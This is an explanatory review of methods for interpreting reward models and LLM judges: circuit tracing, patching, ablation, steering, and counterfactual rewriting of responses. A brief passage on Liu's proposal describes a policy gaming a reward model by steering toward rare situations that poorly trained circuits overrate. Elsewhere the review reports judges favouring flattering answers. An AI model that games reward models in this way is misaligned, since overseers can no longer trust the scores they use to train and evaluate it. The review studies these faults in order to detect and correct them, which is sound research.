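Patching needs two inputs, so Feldhus and colleagues paired texts with opposite labels, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, or the preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench. Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens. This avoids the misalignment that may have spoiled Nadaf's patches, but it limits the RewardBench sample to 150 to 200 pairs.

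The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task alone, too many to patch one at a time. Edge attribution patching instead estimates all their effects together.

1. Run the judge on the clean and the corrupted input, and save every component's output from both runs.
2. Go backwards through the corrupted run once to get the gradient at every component's input, which is the change in the expected rating per unit of change in that input.
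3. For each connection from a sender S to a later receiver R, multiply the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver.
4. Combine the results over all pairs, rank the connections by size, and keep the top k as the circuit.

The formula for step 3 is

score(S → R) = m · (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

where m is +1 or −1, depending on which text has the higher rating, so that pairs in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose that m is +1, the sender's output changes by (2, −1), and the gradient at the receiver is (0.3, 0.1). The score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so restoring this one connection should raise the expected rating by about half a point. For connections between token positions, the formula also multiplies by the attention weight.

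The method requires only a differentiable quantity, so it would work on a reward model with the score r in place of EV. Each connection into the output layer would then be assigned the difference in its sender's direct attribution between the two responses, apart from the final rescaling. The connections between internal components would cover the indirect effects.

### A shared evaluator and format-specific branches

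For each task, Feldhus and colleagues traced one circuit for giving a 1-to-5 rating and another for answering a question about the same texts in words, such as yes or no. They call the overlap of the two circuits the latent evaluator, and the parts that belong to only one circuit the task formatters. They theorize that the evaluator computes one judgement, which the formatters then convert, sometimes badly, into a digit or a word.

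The attention heads fit this order only partly. On the grammar task, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model has three shared heads, all in its last three layers (45 to 47), while eight of the nine heads specific to ratings are in layers 6 to 26. The shared heads mostly carry information from the end of the question to the position where the judge answers, which any answer format requires. The sentence-similarity task fits the theory better, since six of its ten shared heads are in layers 20 to 26.

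Different judging tasks also share components. In the same Gemma model, the grammar and RewardBench circuits have 49% of their combined components in common. This overlap alone is weak evidence of a general evaluator, because Li and Subramani found that circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for unrelated tasks consist largely of the same MLP layers. Feldhus and colleagues compared the latent evaluator with circuits for two sets of factual questions. With 200 question pairs and 200 connections, the factual circuits contained 64% to 90% of the evaluator in the two models they checked, against about 5% by chance. Much of the evaluator therefore seems to consist of components that the model uses generally to read a text and answer a question about it.

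### How much of the rating the circuit restores

To test a circuit, Feldhus and colleagues run the judge on the corrupted input and restore the clean activations on the circuit's connections only. Recovery is the share of the original gap that this brings back:

recovery = (EV_circuit − EV_corrupted) / (EV_clean − EV_corrupted)

Suppose the judge gives the good response an expected rating of 4.6 and the bad one 1.8. If restoring 200 connections raises the bad run's rating to 4.4, recovery is 2.6 / 2.8, or 0.93. This is the ratio Wong and colleagues used, applied to a set of connections instead of a single patch.

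In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 connections recovered nearly the whole gap, while random connections recovered almost nothing. The larger Gemma model needed only five connections on RewardBench, with a median recovery of 1.02. The smaller Gemma model's recovery stayed near zero on RewardBench and on the Yelp reviews, even with 200 connections. Llama's recovery rose slowly on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On Yelp, it peaked at about 0.40 and then declined as more connections were added.

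These recovery scores come from real interventions, so errors in the gradient estimates cannot inflate them. But high recovery is easier to reach than it looks, because a late component's clean output already contains the result of everything the clean run computed before it. Copying the whole final vector at the answer position would give a recovery of exactly 1 for any model and any task, but it would not explain how the model judges. If five late connections restore the rating, they may only be passing on a judgement that the model formed earlier.

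The reported medians also do not show how recovery varies between pairs. If recovery is 0 on one pair, 1 on another and 2 on a third, the median is a perfect 1. Feldhus and colleagues also do not describe measuring recovery on pairs not used to find the circuit. They did trace circuits again with changed prompts. Rewording the question changed the circuits about as much as using different data did, and renaming labels, such as "Sentence" to "Input", changed them more. For Qwen 7B on sentence similarity, the overlap with the original 200 connections was 67% with a reworded question and 42% when the labels were renamed as well. Some of the connections therefore depend on the exact form of the prompt.

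### Removing the evaluator

Feldhus and colleagues next merged the evaluator's components from three tasks, zeroed them, and tested the models on general knowledge. If the evaluator is used only for judging, removing it should leave that knowledge intact. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLP layers, repeating this three times. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after removing the evaluator, with the average for random removal in brackets.

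| Judge | Components removed | Medical questions | Completing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78 → 48 (20) | 45 → 5 (3) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8 MLPs | 76 → 47 (22) | 63 → 6 (12) |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79 → 18 (56) | 60 → 50 (63) |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 2 MLPs | 88 → 85 (63) | 62 → 54 (54) |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 3 MLPs | 79 → 82 (80) | 59 → 46 (62) |

They conclude that the evaluator is a separate module in every model except the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, because removing it generally did less damage than removing random components. But removing the evaluator leaves the two smallest models almost unable to complete facts. In the largest model, removing random components hardly affects performance on the medical questions, so comparing against that control is little different from comparing against the intact model.

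The control is also lenient. Feldhus and colleagues drew the random components from the whole network, including early layers that all later layers depend on. For the larger Qwen model, the three random draws on medical questions had a standard deviation of 31 points, as one would expect if some draws included components from an essential layer and others didn't. Random components from the same layers as the circuit would make a fairer comparison.

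For the judging tasks, the appendix describes a different intervention, which replaces the evaluator's connections one by one with their values from the corrupted input. Ratings changed little at first and then collapsed. This is the reverse of the recovery test, and the collapse is expected because the judge receives more and more of a bad text's activations. Showing that the evaluator matters more for judging than for knowledge would require applying the same ablation, with the same random controls, to both.

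### Steering ratings and moving activations between formats

The steering test took the average difference between high-rated and low-rated texts at each of the evaluator's components, then added twice that average while the judge rated texts for another task. Directions computed this way from the grammar task raised Qwen 7B's average rating on the sentence-inference task from 2.75 to 4.94, and its average on RewardBench to 4.99. In a control on the smaller Gemma model, real directions raised sentence-similarity ratings from 3.44 to 4.61, while ten sets of random directions of the same size all lowered them, to between 1.80 and 2.21. The effect therefore depends on the direction added, not just its size.

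It is less clear that the direction encodes quality. The steered judge gave almost every text a 5 regardless of quality, and the standard deviation of Qwen's ratings on the inference task fell from 1.53 to 0.05. A direction that meant "answer with a high digit" would have the same effect and would be equally useful on every rating task. Steering ratings with a direction from yes-or-no answers could distinguish the two explanations, but it failed. Qwen 7B's average rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08, and the averages of the larger Qwen and Gemma models hardly changed. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to the formatters, but a direction specific to digits explains the result at least as well.

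They then copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt that the judge rated highly into a classification prompt whose normal answer was negative. In Qwen 7B this flipped at least 99% of verdicts on four tasks, including all 84 RewardBench pairs. It flipped far fewer RewardBench verdicts in the other judges: 41% for the larger Qwen model, 22% for Llama (2 of 9 pairs), 8% for the smaller Gemma model and 5% for the larger one. Across all models and tasks, the flip rate exceeded 50% in 7 of 24 cases.

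Feldhus and colleagues take successful transfers as evidence for a shared judgement and attribute most failures to formatters that do not accept it. If results are interpreted this way, no pattern of results could count against the theory. They acknowledge that a failure could also mean that the activations are specific to one format. The evaluator includes MLP layers at the positions of the text, and the inserted activations come from a better text, so even a successful transfer may only show that the activations carry part of the better text's content, from which the judge computes a new verdict.

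If a sound judgement were hidden behind a poor formatter, reading it directly should give better ratings. On RewardBench, a single direction that they trained in one attention head had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.54 with the human labels. The expected rating, which needs only the judge's ordinary output, did better in four of the five models. (Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes, too, beat the verdict by much only on two benchmarks.)

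### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit with perfect recovery may not be the only one. If either of two components is enough to restore the output, two researchers could publish circuits that each have a recovery of 1 but share no components.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternative explanations of a network's behaviour, using networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each had 536 consistent ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished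 handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These networks are tiny, and training them on several logic gates at once (up to four) reduced the number of explanations. The judges show the same problem, even though a large model that has to do many things may leave less room for alternatives. Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits with a second gradient rule, and the two methods shared 42% of their combined connections. They also compared their circuits with those from ACDC, which tests each connection in a separate run and removes it if little changes. Only 2% to 3% of the combined connections matched, although that comparison used one task and ten pairs. All these overlaps are above chance, and agreement is higher for components than for connections.

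Some of the disagreement may be harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that discovery methods can recover structurally different circuits that implement the same computation. In other cases the conclusions conflict. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes an experiment in which zero ablation and replacement with activations from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping the examples for equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit.

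Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can help predict or control a model even if others fit equally well. But for someone who wants to remove a bias from a reward model, a second path that produces the bias is a problem, because the bias will remain after the first is edited.

### A stricter test

Recovery measures whether a set of connections is enough, but not what the connections carry. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both. The researcher first states a hypothesis about what each part of the circuit represents. The test then replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives the example of a component hypothesized to detect whether a number is even. If the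 hypothesis is right, replacing its activation on one even number with its activation on any other should make no difference.

A researcher might hypothesize that a certain head in a judge passes on whether a response is correct. To test this, the researcher would replace the head's output with its output on another correct response, perhaps a much shorter one about a different subject. If the rating changes, the head carries information besides correctness. Components outside the circuit get activations from random texts, so the test intervenes on every connection in the network, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains. The recovery test, by contrast, takes all its restored activations from the same clean text, so a head that tracks length can look as good as one that tracks correctness.

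Causal scrubbing takes a lot of computation because it has to follow every path through the network separately. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) explains that the number of paths grows exponentially, which makes the test impractical for complicated hypotheses. The test is also hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights forced to zero to make their circuits simple, and even those circuits do not fully meet the standard. In the same work, circuits found by activation patching got good scores much more easily but were less satisfying on inspection. Yet *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests, below full causal abstraction, which requires the explanation and the network to respond alike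 to interventions.

### Where gradient estimates fail

The circuits also depend on the gradient estimates used to select their connections. These estimates use the slope at the starting activation, so they can be inaccurate when a patch moves the activation far from there. For example, if the output is a² and a patch moves a from 1 to 3, the output increases by 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so the gradient estimate for a step of 2 is 4, half the true change.

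Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct this by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion:

estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient itself changes. In the example, H is 2 and the added term is ½ · 2 · 2² = 4, which gives exactly 8. H would be enormous for a real network, but the formula needs only the product Hδ, which one more backward pass supplies. For large changes, they divide the patch into several steps and correct each one.

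Most of the relevant curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. In three model families, curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

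The table gives errors for single attention heads, measured against real activation patching. Each figure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, a model has to complete a sentence by choosing the correct name from two people's names.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
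| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well on names in GPT-2 and Llama. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head up to 12th. In Pythia, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error.

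On the factual questions in the table, more than 90% of the error remains after five steps, and curvature may not be the only cause. Integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient along the path from one activation to the other, should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But on Pythia's name task, its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35, so something besides curvature must contribute to the error there, perhaps a difference in how the estimates and the true effects were computed.

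Since real patches are too slow to check everything, Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign, the size of the correction relative to the gradient estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

In the a² example, R is 1, so the missing part is as large as the estimate. In Pythia, flagging components with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation.

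The accuracy of gradient estimates varies by model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the estimates with real patches in two robot-control models and found close agreement in only one. The estimates may be slightly more accurate for reward models, because their score does not pass through the final step that turns a language model's outputs into probabilities, and that step adds curvature. In one Pythia layer, the gradient error was 33% for the raw output and 41% for its log-probability. However, Zhang and Wang mostly changed a single word or name, while two responses in a preference pair differ throughout, so the changes to the activations are likely to be larger.

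Feldhus and colleagues attribute the smaller Gemma model's near-zero recovery on RewardBench to a judging circuit entangled with the model's knowledge. Recovery would also be near zero if errors in the gradient estimates had put the wrong connections at the top of the ranking. Ranking a sample of connections by actual patching would help distinguish these explanations.

### A proposal to train reward models with circuits

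The position paper *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes using circuits to improve reward models. Liu argues that these models are trained on few examples of unusual situations and develop separate, poorly trained circuits for them. A policy can then earn undeserved reward by moving towards such situations.

The proposed method first looks for neurons whose average activation differs between rare and common cases, groups those that are active together into circuits, and uses patching to confirm that these circuits affect the score. It then rates each circuit's vulnerability by how inconsistent it is on similar inputs, how strongly small disturbances change the score, and how few of the rare cases activate it. Finally, it trains the reward model on new examples that activate the vulnerable circuits, penalises variation in their activations, gradually increases the weight on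 rare cases, and combines several reward models.

Liu reports no experiments. The support for specialised circuits comes from earlier studies of how language models process rare words, and nobody has shown that reward models have comparable circuits for rare preferences. Liu also gives a formula, without proof, that bounds the error on rare cases by the number of specialised circuits.

Parts of the training objective could also do harm. A circuit that helps to tell good responses from bad ones must be more active on some than on others, so penalising all variation in its activity would weaken that distinction as well as reduce noise. Each new example also needs a target score, whereas preference pairs provide only comparisons. Because the method repairs particular circuits, it would also have to handle cases where several circuits explain the same behaviour equally well. One could test Liu's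 central claim without new training by ablating the selected neurons in an existing reward model and checking whether accuracy falls more on rare pairs than on common pairs that the model ranked equally well before ablation.

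## Testing explanations by rewriting the response

Researchers can test an explanation by rewriting a response so that one property changes, then comparing the reward model's scores for the two versions. Patching, ablation and edits to the output layer instead change the network and keep the text fixed. Rewriting needs only the scores, so it works even when researchers can't access the model's activations.

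### Why one rewrite misleads

The simplest way to check whether a reward model favours long responses is to take the average score of the long responses in a dataset and subtract the average score of the short ones. But the long responses may also be more accurate or better formatted, and the difference would include those properties too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore define the effect of an attribute through two versions of the same response:

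effect = average of r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))

The responses y(1) and y(0) are identical except that y(1) has the attribute and y(0) lacks it. A dataset contains only one of the two, so GPT-4o writes the other, with an instruction to change nothing else.

When GPT-4o rewrites a response to change one attribute, it also changes others, and it nearly always corrects typos. For example, a film review full of typos scored −7.6 on the reward model FsfairX. GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer started with a vowel, but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the typo fixes may account for some or all of the difference.

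Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back to start with a vowel but left the typos corrected. This version also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is 0.

### The estimator and a worked example

For a response that starts without the attribute, the estimate is

δ = r(rewrite) − r(rewrite of the rewrite)

and for a response that starts with it, the sign is reversed. The average of δ over all responses estimates the effect, and the original's own score drops out. Suppose that each rewrite adds a side effect e to the score. For a short answer, the longer rewrite scores "long + e₁", and the rewrite that shortens it again scores "short + e₂". Their difference is the effect of length plus e₁ − e₂, which averages to zero if both side effects come from the same distribution.

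Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction and if they add to the score separately from the attribute. They describe these conditions as sufficient and do not claim that they always hold.

A table in their appendix shows eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of explanations written for an online forum, with scores from ArmoRM and the effect of length calculated both ways.

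| Answer | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten twice | Effect, one rewrite | Effect, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: shooter games | 0.11672 | 0.15462 | 0.14736 | 0.03790 | 0.00726 |
| Short: solid-state drives | 0.13385 | 0.17354 | 0.16327 | 0.03969 | 0.01027 |
| Short: aluminium foil | 0.07861 | 0.09543 | 0.10411 | 0.01682 | −0.00868 |
| Short: industrialisation | 0.10642 | 0.12827 | 0.12078 | 0.02185 | 0.00749 |
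| Long: cricket | 0.14019 | 0.13259 | 0.12511 | 0.00760 | −0.00748 |
| Long: gravity | 0.07939 | 0.07770 | 0.08309 | 0.00169 | 0.00539 |
| Long: the website Digg | 0.13708 | 0.11329 | 0.10987 | 0.02379 | −0.00342 |
| Long: hurricanes | 0.13520 | 0.13426 | 0.13970 | 0.00094 | 0.00544 |
| Average | | | | 0.0188 | 0.0020 |

Length appears to add 0.0188 to the score when measured with one rewrite, but adds 0.0020 with two, which is within one standard error of zero. The short answers account for most of the difference. They gained 0.029 on average when GPT-4o lengthened them, and kept 86% of that gain when it shortened them again. The answer about shooter games began in lower case with a repeated word, and both rewrites fixed these errors.

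Side effects may not be the only reason the estimate is smaller. The estimator treats length as either long or short, so it doesn't account for a second rewrite that removes only part of the added length. The original answer about solid-state drives just lists "smaller form factors", but the version that GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened still explains that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. The two rewrites therefore differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite, which also makes the estimate smaller. Reporting the effect per word would correct for this.

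### Checks against a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE, which uses double rewrites, in two cases where they knew the true effect. In the first, they added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, in increasing amounts. The simple difference in averages and the single-rewrite estimate grew more negative, while RATE stayed near zero. In the second, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should not depend on length, and selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated. The simple difference rose with this correlation, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE again stayed near zero.

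The true effect is zero in both cases, so an estimator that shrank every effect would also pass. The third test estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score, which should be positive. As Reber and colleagues made the helpful answers in the dataset more complex, the simple difference grew, while RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant. This shows that RATE resists the misleading correlation, but not that its estimate has the right size, because nobody knows the true effect. A reward model with a planted length bonus of known size would allow a test of whether RATE estimates the size correctly.

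On existing reward models, the simple difference gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing unmatched responses. If so, FsfairX may prefer something that tends to come with length, which is another possible reason why fixing the neurons that track length did not change its preference for longer responses. However, the incomplete shortening described above would also make RATE's estimate too small, so testing this suggestion requires checking how much the rewrites differ in length. Similarly, Fein and colleagues produced their wordy maths answers with a single rewrite, so the penalty on wordiness may include the effect of other changes that the language model made.

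### An effect is not always a bias

RATE measures how much an attribute changes a reward model's score, but people may share the model's preference for that attribute. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) added human judgements to double rewriting. For each of five attributes, they rewrote the answers to 100 questions twice and asked three people to choose between the two versions. They then gave the same pairs to four reward models trained on Skywork's data and to three commercial language models acting as judges.

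Across the attributes, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed on more than half. Lists had the strongest effect among the highlighted results, with models choosing the list version 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs. The commercial judges chose the flattering answer in 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Without the comparison with people, we couldn't distinguish a reasonable preference for lists from an unreasonable one for vague or flattering answers.

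### Rewriting until the preference flips

RATE gives an average over many responses, whereas *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a single comparison using 15 fixed attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o marks the relevant words in a response and rewrites the response around them, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. If the reward model's preference flips, the rewrite is a counterfactual, and Jiang and colleagues count the attribute as strongly relevant. If the preference does not flip, the rewrite is a semifactual, and they count the attribute as weakly relevant.

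The method was tested on three small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. For each of the two responses in a comparison, it looked for a rewrite that flipped the model's preference. It found one for both responses in 69% of comparisons from the harmless part of HH-RLHF, 80% from the helpful part, and only 33% from HelpSteer2, whose answers are much longer. Two other ways of generating rewrites succeeded in at most 26% of comparisons. As expected, the model trained on the harmless data was the most sensitive to changes in harmfulness. The method also exposed faults. For example, when a user asked about betting on dog fights, that model gave a refusal a higher score after GPT-4o made it disrespectful or added false information.

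Whether a preference flips depends on the size of the original gap as well as on the attribute. If two responses score 5 and 1, and a rewrite lowers the better one's score by 3 points, the attribute counts as weakly relevant. If they score 5 and 4.5, and a rewrite lowers the better one's score by 0.6, the attribute counts as strongly relevant, although the effect is a fifth as large. Flip rates are therefore hard to compare across datasets. The method also has no second rewrite to cancel side effects.

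### Training a model to state the reason

A fixed list of attributes can miss what a reward model responds to. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the explainer, to read two responses and write a free-form explanation of why one scored higher.

1. GPT-4o writes reasons for 4,825 pairs, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes several reasons for each of 4,000 pairs.
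3. GPT-5.4 mini tests each reason with two edits. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the score.
4. The explainer trains with DPO to prefer reasons that passed both tests over reasons that did not.

The table gives pass rates in per cent for FsfairX on 300 new pairs, with three reasons per pair. Both trained versions are built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the contrastive method, GPT-4o picked three attributes per pair from Jiang and colleagues' list.

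| Source of the reasons | Adding raises score | Removing lowers score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method | 27.44 | 28.33 | 21.05 |
| GPT-4o | 45.64 | 43.51 | 35.57 |
| Explainer, after step 1 | 45.00 | 42.46 | 32.33 |
| Explainer, after step 4 | 65.33 | 58.55 | 48.44 |

Training on feedback from the scores added 16 points for the same model. For a Skywork model, the best explainer passed both tests 41.43% of the time, compared with 35.00% for GPT-4o. For RM-Mistral, the best explainer passed both 45.32% of the time, compared with 38.11% for GPT-4o.

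He and colleagues also gave a judge each reason with the two responses, in random order, and asked which response the reason favoured. For FsfairX's best explainer, the judge picked the higher-scoring response 91.56% of the time. So most of the reasons describe something that the higher-scoring response does more, yet fewer than half pass both edits. A reason can correctly describe how two responses differ without naming what caused the difference in their scores, just as a probe can detect a property that has no effect.

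### Why about half of the reasons fail

GPT-5 mini made the edits in this evaluation. The three pass rates in the last row imply that about 17% of the reasons passed only when it added the behaviour, 10% passed only when it removed the behaviour, and 25% passed neither test.

Some of the failures probably never reached the reward model. Before any rewriting, a language model checks that the behaviour is present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other one, and reasons that fail this check are dropped. The best explainer's rates fit 588, 527 and 436 out of all 900 reasons, so the dropped ones seem to count as failures. The contrastive method's rates also suggest this. If the edits moved scores at random, about half the reasons would pass each test and a quarter would pass both. Its rates of 27% and 28% are too far below half to be explained by noise. Its attributes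 often did not distinguish the two responses or pointed in the wrong direction, as the judge's low ratings for them confirm. He et al. do not report how many reasons failed at each stage, and without that number the 48.44% cannot be compared properly with the 25% expected by chance.

Imperfect rewriting must explain some of the other failures, because He and colleagues rewrite only once. If the rewriting model also tidies every text, scores rise in both tests, so the adding test passes too often and the removing test fails too often. The adding test passed more often than the removing test in eight of the nine combinations of reward model and fully trained explainer, by 2.5 to 9 points. This gap is consistent with tidying, but its size suggests that tidying causes only a small part of the failures.

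Side effects that differ from one edit to the next are harder to measure. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks a confused question about ocean waves, and the stated reason for preferring the better answer is that it invites the user to specify the type of wave. To add this behaviour to the worse answer, the rewriting model replaced an irrelevant question about the moon with a question about wave types, and the score rose by 2.47. To remove the behaviour from the better answer, it deleted one sentence, and the score fell by 0.31. Both edits count as a pass, although the first also removed an irrelevant question and had about eight times the effect.

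Two language models rated the edits on 50 pairs above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should. One of the raters, GPT-5 mini, had also written the edits. Such ratings can miss a change that affects the score, so Reber and colleagues correct for side effects instead of trying to spot them.

A pass is also a weak result, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. Changes can also be too large. In one FsfairX example about mixing paint, the two answers differ by 1.14 points. Adding each of the three stated behaviours to the worse answer raised its score by 0.48, 1.10 and 0.27, which together exceed the gap. Removing one of them from the better answer, by adding conversational padding, lowered its score by 3.28 points, well below that of the other answer. The padding clearly affects FsfairX's score, but the edit changed the score by much more than the difference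 it was supposed to explain. Dividing each score change by the original gap would reveal such cases, and a second rewrite in each direction would remove shared side effects.

The reasons are still useful for training. He et al. took pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, collected the reasons that passed both tests, and trained the models on rejected responses rewritten to show those behaviours. FsfairX's accuracy on RewardHackBench rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so the targeted examples account for about 3 of the 7.6 points gained.

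### Rewriting the text and holding a component

Rewriting a response can show that an attribute of the text affects the score, and roughly by how much, but not which components produce the effect, because networks with very different internals can give the same scores. In the earlier example with components A, B and C, a rewrite that reduced the length signal x from 2 to 0 would lower the score by 6 whether B produced the whole effect, C did, or they shared it.

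A combined experiment would connect the two kinds of evidence through a form of mediation analysis, with the attribute as the treatment and the suspected component as the mediator.

1. Rewrite a response twice, to get a version y₁ with the attribute and a version y₀ without it.
2. Score both. The difference is the effect of the attribute.
3. Score y₁ again while holding the suspected component at its activation on y₀. Call the result r_held.
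4. Calculate the share of the effect that disappears:

share = (r(y₁) − r_held) / (r(y₁) − r(y₀))

Suppose that y₁ scores 3.0, y₀ scores 1.8, and y₁ scores 2.1 with the component held. The share is 0.9 / 1.2, so 75% of the effect depends on that component. The formula should use averages over many responses, because the effect on a single response can be close to zero, as in the ArmoRM table, which makes the ratio meaningless. Holding other components from the same layer would show whether the result is specific to the suspected one. Holding the suspected component while rewriting a different attribute, such as tone, would show whether the result is specific to length.

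This is a noising patch with better inputs, because y₁ and y₀ should differ in only one way. Backup components, such as C in the earlier example, can still hide the role of the component being held fixed.

Length is the hardest attribute to test because the two versions have different numbers of tokens, so a position-by-position patch like Nadaf's can miss the last token. Holding the component fixed only at the last token would avoid the misalignment, but it would miss anything the component does earlier in the text. Attributes are easier to test when changing them keeps the number of tokens the same, such as when a doubtful adverb replaces a confident one.

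Another option is to change the prompt and keep the response fixed. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does this in two text-generating models, matching activations by their position in the response. Patching the two groups of tokens that seemed most important recovered 16.2% of the prompt's effect on the output in one model and 19.3% in the other, so most of the effect ran through something else. In reward models, the same design would suit studying agreement with the user, because the experimenter could change the answer that the user suggests in the prompt and leave the response unchanged.

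No published study appears to have run the combined experiment on a reward model. Fein and colleagues come closest in their work on wordy maths answers and a length direction, but they rewrote the answers only once. They also deleted the direction from the final vector instead of holding an earlier component at its previous value, so their result does not show where in the network the effect arises.

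FsfairX would be a good place to start. Reber and colleagues have estimated how length affects its score, and Shinoda and colleagues have identified neurons in it that track length. Holding those neurons' activations fixed while GPT-4o rewrites responses to change only their length would show whether the neurons account for any of that effect.
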